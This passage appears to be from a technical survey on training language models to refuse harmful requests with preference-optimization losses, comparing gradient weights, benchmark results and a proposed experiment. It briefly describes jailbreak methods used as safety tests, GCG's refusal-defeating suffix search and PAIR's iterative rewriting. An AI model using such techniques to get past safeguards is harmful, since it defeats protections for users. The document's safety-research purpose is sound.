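Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, agree that the margin is a poor guide to safety, but their remedy does not protect the refusal. They argue that a model overfits to whichever answer in a pair it "comprehends" better. Their measure of comprehension is the mutual information between prompt and answer:

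I(y) = H(y) − H(y | x).

H(y) is the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt, and H(y | x) is the same average with the prompt. The measure is high when the prompt greatly narrows what the model expects. It tracks comprehension only loosely, because a model can be certain about a stock phrase without having learned when to use it.

They tested the idea on 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half with harmful prompts. Every pair with a harmful prompt was decisive or close to it, with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. They split the data at the median difference in mutual information, kept the same share of harmful prompts in both halves, and trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B on each half with ordinary DPO. Models trained on the half with larger differences had larger margins but were less safe. Mistral scored 1.3 points higher on StrongREJECT, a set of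 harmful requests, and 4 points higher on the unsafe prompts in XSTest when trained on the half with smaller differences.

These differences are small, and 4 points on XSTest is only eight prompts. The result still supports the view that a larger margin need not make a model safer, but it does not establish that mutual information is the reason. Pairs with a large difference may also differ more in length or style, which would let the model widen the margin without learning much about safety.

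B-DPO gives the two answers separate factors:

u(c) = 2I(r)^k / (I(c)^k + I(r)^k) and u(r) = 2I(c)^k / (I(c)^k + I(r)^k),

where k sets the strength of the adjustment and is 1.5 in the main experiments. A scaling factor keeps the shared weight the same as DPO's. The coefficients are therefore βσ(−m)u(c) on the chosen answer and βσ(−m)u(r) on the rejected one.

On harmful prompts, the safe answer usually had the higher mutual information. If it is twice that of the harmful answer, u(c) is 0.52 and u(r) is 1.48. B-DPO then reduces the pull on the refusal by about half and increases the push on the harmful answer by about half. By the entanglement condition, this makes the refusal's probability more likely to fall, whereas the other losses in this group are designed to make that less likely.

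Even so, it produced safer models than DPO. The table gives the share of safe responses to StrongREJECT, GCG and PAIR. GCG searches for a suffix that defeats the model's refusal, and PAIR uses another model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

| Model | StrongREJECT, DPO | StrongREJECT, B-DPO | GCG, DPO | GCG, B-DPO | PAIR, DPO | PAIR, B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 84.0% | 92.0% | 93.5% | 98.6% | 76% | 80% |
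| Mistral 7B | 70.3% | 73.5% | 65.3% | 81.8% | 72% | 80% |
| Vicuna 7B | 78.9% | 85.6% | 90.5% | 90.9% | 56% | 58% |

The PAIR test had only 50 prompts, so the differences in its results amount to between one and four prompts. General abilities changed little. Zhao, Wang and colleagues used only the unsafe part of XSTest, so they did not measure over-refusal. A stronger push against harmful answers could well increase it.

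Their ablation on Qwen2 makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the balancing alone. On StrongREJECT, DPO scored 84.0%. Adding only the separate factors gave 85.3%, adding only the scaling factor gave 86.6%, and using both gave 92.0%. The scaling factor by itself changes the size of each pair's update but not its direction, and it helped at least as much as changing the balance between the answers. The larger gain from using both could come from a real interaction or from variation between runs.

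Zhao, Wang and colleagues did not track whether the chosen answers lost probability, so B-DPO does not refute the case for protecting refusals. Pushing the rejected answer down harder might work well when that answer clearly complies, since some of the lost probability can go to other refusals. It would be a poor choice when both answers are refusals, because it would lower the probability of an answer that the model should keep.

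### What protection can cost

A tie to the reference model preserves that model's faults as well as its strengths. DPOP and bounded DPO both measure the refusal against its reference probability, so they offer little protection if that probability is one in a million. Suan's tie also acts on harmful answers. The models in Suan's experiments started with an attack success rate of about 42%, and the tie pulled them back towards that behavior throughout training. This may be part of the trade-off for keeping over-refusal low.

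Supervised terms have a different drawback. They raise the probability of the exact refusals in the data, including their wording, tone and length. If most of those refusals begin with the same apology, the model learns the apology along with the decision to refuse. Bilibili's developers had a similar problem with human-written refusals.

In the B-DPO experiments, Zhao, Wang and colleagues also tested Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), which combines a preference loss with a supervised term and has no reference model. Mistral trained with CPO responded safely to 49% of GCG attacks and 20% of PAIR attacks, down from 77% and 32% before preference training. The lack of a reference model could explain the drop, but the supervised term was not enough to prevent it.

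Protecting the chosen answer's probability is harmful when that answer is unsafe, as most chosen answers are under PKU-SafeRLHF's original labels. When both answers in a pair are harmful, DPO only teaches the model to prefer the milder one, but a supervised term also trains the model to write it. Developers who add such a term need to remove these pairs first, as SafeDPO does, or apply the term only to chosen answers that a judge has labeled safe.

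## Which pairs steer training as margins grow

A positive gradient weight scales a single pair's update without changing its direction. But training adds up updates from many pairs, some pushing the model towards refusal and some away from it, so the weights help determine the direction of the combined update.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that DPO gives every pair the same weight at the first update, even when the pairs have very different gaps in rated quality. The weights then fall fastest for the pairs that are easiest to separate, which are often those where one response is clearly better.

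### A decisive pair and a pair of refusals

An unpublished calculation with the tokens No, Never and Yes can show how influence over training passes from one kind of pair to the other. The token vectors are again (−1, 1) for No, (−2, 1) for Never and (1, 1) for Yes, with starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. One harmful prompt has the decisive pair "No over Yes", and another has the pair of refusals "No over Never". Each prompt has its own hidden state, training changes only the hidden states, and β is 1.

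The difference d between the chosen and rejected token vectors is (−2, 0) for the decisive pair and (1, 0) for the pair of refusals.

1. The hidden state moves at the rate σ(−m) d.
2. The margin is the dot product of d with the total movement, so it grows at the rate dm/dt = c σ(−m), where c = ‖d‖². That makes c = 4 for the decisive pair and c = 1 for the pair of refusals.
3. Since σ(−m) = 1/(1 + eᵐ), this becomes (1 + eᵐ) dm = c dt. Integrating from m = 0 at t = 0 gives m + eᵐ = 1 + ct.

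Time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The size of each update is the weight times the length of d.

| Time | Weight, decisive | Weight, two refusals | Update, decisive | Update, two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The decisive pair's update starts twice as large as the other pair's and ends about half as large. Late in training, eᵐ is roughly ct, so the weight is about 1/(ct) and the update is about 1/(‖d‖t). Pairs whose answers differ more therefore contribute more at first and less later.

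*PairIT* (2026), a paper on molecule design, derives a related bound showing that DPO's gradient shrinks at least exponentially as the margin grows. If margins grow with the difference in quality, the bound is tightest for the pairs that differ most in quality. In the token example, the gradient shrinks more slowly than exponentially over time because the margin grows only logarithmically with time.

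The decisive pair loses influence because the model has already learned the preference it teaches. At t = 5, the model answers Yes to that pair's prompt only 1.6% of the time. It answers Yes to the other prompt 91% of the time, and the pair of refusals is still raising that figure.

### Which losses delay the crossover

The same steps work for other weight functions. For the sigmoid loss they give sinh m + m = ct/2. For a decisive pair with SafeDPO's offset D, they give m + e^(m−D) = ct + e^(−D). For rDPO with ε = 0.1 they give

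m + 8 log((9 + eᵐ)/10) = 1.125ct.

The table uses the same learning rate throughout. The last column is the probability of Yes on the prompt with two refusals.

| Loss | Crossover time | Update at t = 5, decisive | Update at t = 5, two refusals | Yes at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 91% |
| Sigmoid loss | 2.6 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 82% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 1.8, reversed at 3.7 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 96% |
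| SafeDPO, D = 4 | 3.3 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 91% |
| SafeDPO, D = 10 | 6.1 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 91% |

The sigmoid loss delays the crossover mostly by slowing training overall. It starts at half of DPO's weight, and doubling the learning rate to compensate brings the crossover forward to 1.3. SafeDPO's offset raises only the decisive pair's weight, so its delay isn't a result of slower training. With rDPO, the two updates are nearly equal for a while, with the decisive pair's at most about 3% smaller. The decisive pair's update then becomes the larger one again because part of rDPO's weight is constant.

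None of the losses in the table fixes the result for the prompt with two refusals. rDPO makes it slightly worse because it keeps increasing the margin, and the sigmoid loss looks better only because it has changed the model less.

### When the pairs share a hidden state

At one extreme, the two prompts have separate hidden states, and neither pair can affect the other's prompt. At the other, both prompts produce the same hidden state, which two similar harmful requests might come close to doing. The updates then act in opposite directions along the same line, and training stops where they balance, if they ever do. The table shows the probability of Yes at that point when it starts at 30%.

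| Loss | One pair of refusals per decisive pair | Three per decisive pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15% | 44% |
| Sigmoid loss | 4% | approaches 100% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 12% | 48% |
| SafeDPO, D = 4 | 0.3% | 12% |
| SafeDPO, D = 10 | under 0.001% | 9% |

With three pairs of refusals for each decisive pair, DPO makes the model comply more, while adding an offset to the decisive pair makes it comply less. The offset doesn't change the data or the direction of any pair's update, only the weights. Here the pairs of refusals push the model toward compliance, and the weights determine whether that push is stronger than the decisive pair's push away from it.

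The sigmoid loss does well when the decisive pair has the stronger effect at the start, but very badly otherwise. Once the pairs of refusals lower the decisive pair's margin below zero, the sigmoid loss gives that pair less and less weight, as it would a probable labeling error. DPO gives it more weight, which is why its result levels off at 44%.

An offset can at most double the decisive pair's starting weight, so with more than four pairs of refusals per decisive pair, training would start in the wrong direction even with a very large offset. Removing the pairs of refusals instead makes the probability of Yes fall towards zero under every loss in the table.

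### What the calculation leaves out

These thresholds depend on invented vectors, and real prompts fall between the two extremes. Holding the token vectors fixed may also overstate the harm from the pair of refusals, because in the theory of Razin and colleagues, training those vectors helps the chosen token.

Long harmful answers probably make the crossover happen earlier, because they make the decisive pair's margin grow faster. With β = 0.1, the crossover comes at the same margins as with β = 1, but the log-probability gaps are ten times as large. By then, the model with separate hidden states already answers Yes over 99.9% of the time on the prompt with two refusals, so the crossover would matter mainly for other prompts that share parameters with both pairs.

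The calculation also assumes plain gradient descent. Most developers use AdamW, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that the initial gradient is exactly proportional to β and finds larger gradients with larger β in its training runs. AdamW removes much of the effect of a factor that scales every pair's gradient equally, but it does not equalize the contributions of different pairs. If all the weights shrink together, AdamW enlarges the remaining total gradient, most of which then comes from the slower pairs.

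### Measured gradients

Published measurements of gradients by kind of pair come from mathematics and code, where "decisive" and "same-type" have no exact counterpart. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) scored 4,134 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions at steps 50, 150 and 250 of training. The rank correlation between early and late scores fell below 0.5. The score combines the gradient weight with a measure of curvature, but it always falls as the margin grows, so it ranks pairs in the same order as DPO's weight. The pairs with the largest weights early in training therefore often differed from those with the largest weights later, as the calculation would suggest.

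The size of an update depends on both the weight and the gradient of the margin. Wu and colleagues' selection method keeps pairs that the model confidently ranks wrongly, which should have large weights. Yet those pairs produced gradient spikes, more than twice the running median, in 5% of the steps that included them, compared with 21% for the discarded pairs. The discarded pairs' spikes must therefore come mostly from the gradient of the margin. Length may contribute, since the method favors shorter answers.

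In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this other factor before training began, when every weight is 1/2. They trained models to write code, using correct answers from GPT-4o as chosen and incorrect answers from various models as rejected. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the average gradient was 3.1 for rejected answers written by a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 for those the larger model had written itself. So pairs with identical weights can differ considerably in influence.

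A larger gradient did not reliably mean better training. Rejected answers from the original 14-billion-parameter model, before fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers, had a slightly larger average gradient than those from a 7-billion-parameter model (2.3 against 2.2) but led to lower accuracy (59.6% against 61.6%). Easy contrasts can widen the margin without teaching the model much. In an extreme case, training suppressed length-matched gibberish more strongly than any real answer, but accuracy was 60.9%, the same as after training on the chosen answers alone. Real incorrect answers from a 3-billion-parameter model raised accuracy to 62.6%.

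Ou and Zhang compared the average weights of correctly and incorrectly labeled images during training. A similar measurement is missing for refusals, but a developer could make one by logging the average weights of decisive and same-type pairs. This would take almost no extra computation, since DPO already computes every margin.

### Changing the pairs and keeping the loss

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, provide the best evidence that the choice of pairs matters for safety. They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on SafeRLHF data. In each pair, the preferred answer was the more helpful one if both were safe, and the less harmful one otherwise. They then removed pairs in two steps.

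| Training pairs | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |

The loss was the same each time, so the improvement in safety came from the data. Each removal also left fewer pairs to train on, but less training probably doesn't explain the improvement, because DPO training was what made the model safer. More likely, the remaining pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe answer, no longer competed with the others. The second step, which removed pairs of two safe answers, also made the model much less helpful. Some of those pairs were refusals, but others were good answers to harmless questions. Removing only the pairs of refusals might have reduced helpfulness much less.

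Two other results provide weaker evidence for this. In *Safer-Instruct* (2023), DPO on HH-RLHF made models no more harmless than supervised training did, while DPO on a dataset whose answers differed more helped. The paper suggests that HH-RLHF's answers are too similar, but the datasets also differ in other ways. In Zhao and colleagues' B-DPO experiments, training on the half of the data with the larger margins produced the less safe model.

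Very few studies vary both the pairs and the loss. Cai and colleagues did this for code, combining three sources of rejected answers with two losses, DPO and RC-DPO. RC-DPO rescales the average chosen and rejected gradients to the same size, much as ComPO in effect does for a single pair. They counted how often the chosen answer kept its probability while the rejected answer became less likely.

| Source of rejected answers | DPO | RC-DPO |
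|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model | 12.5% | 18.6% |
| Original 14-billion-parameter model | 9.6% | 12.9% |
| Fine-tuned model itself | 5.3% | 1.0% |

The same change to the loss helped with two sources of pairs and hurt with the third, so testing it on a single dataset would have been misleading. The change had little effect on the finished models. On one outside benchmark, changing the source moved average accuracy by up to 5.9 points, while changing the loss moved it by at most 0.7. For code, at least, the choice of pairs mattered more than this correction to the direction.

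### An experiment that could decide

The main failures in refusal training come from different data. Razin and colleagues' models became less safe after training mostly on pairs of refusals. Zhao and colleagues, who proposed DOOR, paired safe answers with harmful ones, so a surplus of same-type pairs can hardly explain why DPO did poorly there. Neither team crossed several weight functions with several mixtures of pairs. An experiment that did could use the same harmful prompts throughout, with three training sets:

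- decisive pairs only;
- the same decisive pairs plus an equal number of refusal pairs;
- the same decisive pairs plus three times as many refusal pairs.

The experiment would train models on each set with DPO, the sigmoid loss, rDPO, and DPO with an offset on decisive pairs. Every run should have the same number of updates and see each decisive pair equally often. Otherwise, adding pairs also changes the amount of training, a common problem in studies of data selection. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, for example, raising the required rating gap from one point to five cut the data from 148,764 pairs to 1,815. Harmless pairs on unrelated topics could fill the smaller sets, if a control run shows that these pairs do not themselves affect refusals.

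A loss with larger weights acts like a higher learning rate, so Ou and Zhang scaled all their weight functions to the same maximum. For preference losses, a reasonable equivalent would be to match the average starting weight and run a small sweep of learning rates for each loss. The refusals should all come from the model in training, since Li and colleagues found that human-written ones inflated the refusal rate. All runs should also use the same corrected safety labels. Nguyen and colleagues show that a large enough safety penalty has the same effect as swapping wrongly ordered pairs, so leaving such pairs in only some runs would mix the effect of the weights with that of the labels.

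The measurements should include the average weight and gradient size for each kind of pair, the log-probability of the chosen refusals, and the share of sampled answers that refuse, comply or make no sense. The samples would show whether probability lost by the chosen refusals goes to other refusals, which Razin and colleagues would call benign displacement, or to compliance, which they would call catastrophic.

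A test of safety training has to measure over-refusal and general output quality as well as safety. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO raised the share of safe answers to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, from 86.0% to 94.2%, but lowered accuracy on an over-refusal test from 91.8% to 80.7%. With some ways of selecting pairs, safety reached 100% while accuracy on that test fell as low as 51.8%. When Cherednichenko and Klypa set β to 0.01, DPO's output deteriorated so much that its attack success rate was not a meaningful measure of safety.

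The competing explanations predict different results. If early fading is the main problem, DPO should do poorly even when trained only on decisive pairs, and an offset or rDPO should help. If the direction of same-type pairs is the main problem, every loss should work with decisive pairs alone, and adding refusal pairs should hurt all of them. The calculation with shared hidden states predicts that the choice of loss should matter little with decisive pairs alone but a lot in the mixed sets, where the offset should do best and the sigmoid loss should go from good to worst as the share of refusal pairs rises.

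Twelve combinations with three random seeds each make 36 runs. SafeDPO reports about 23 minutes for a run on 27,000 pairs, so all 36 would take about 14 hours on similar hardware. Training with three learning rates would take under two days.
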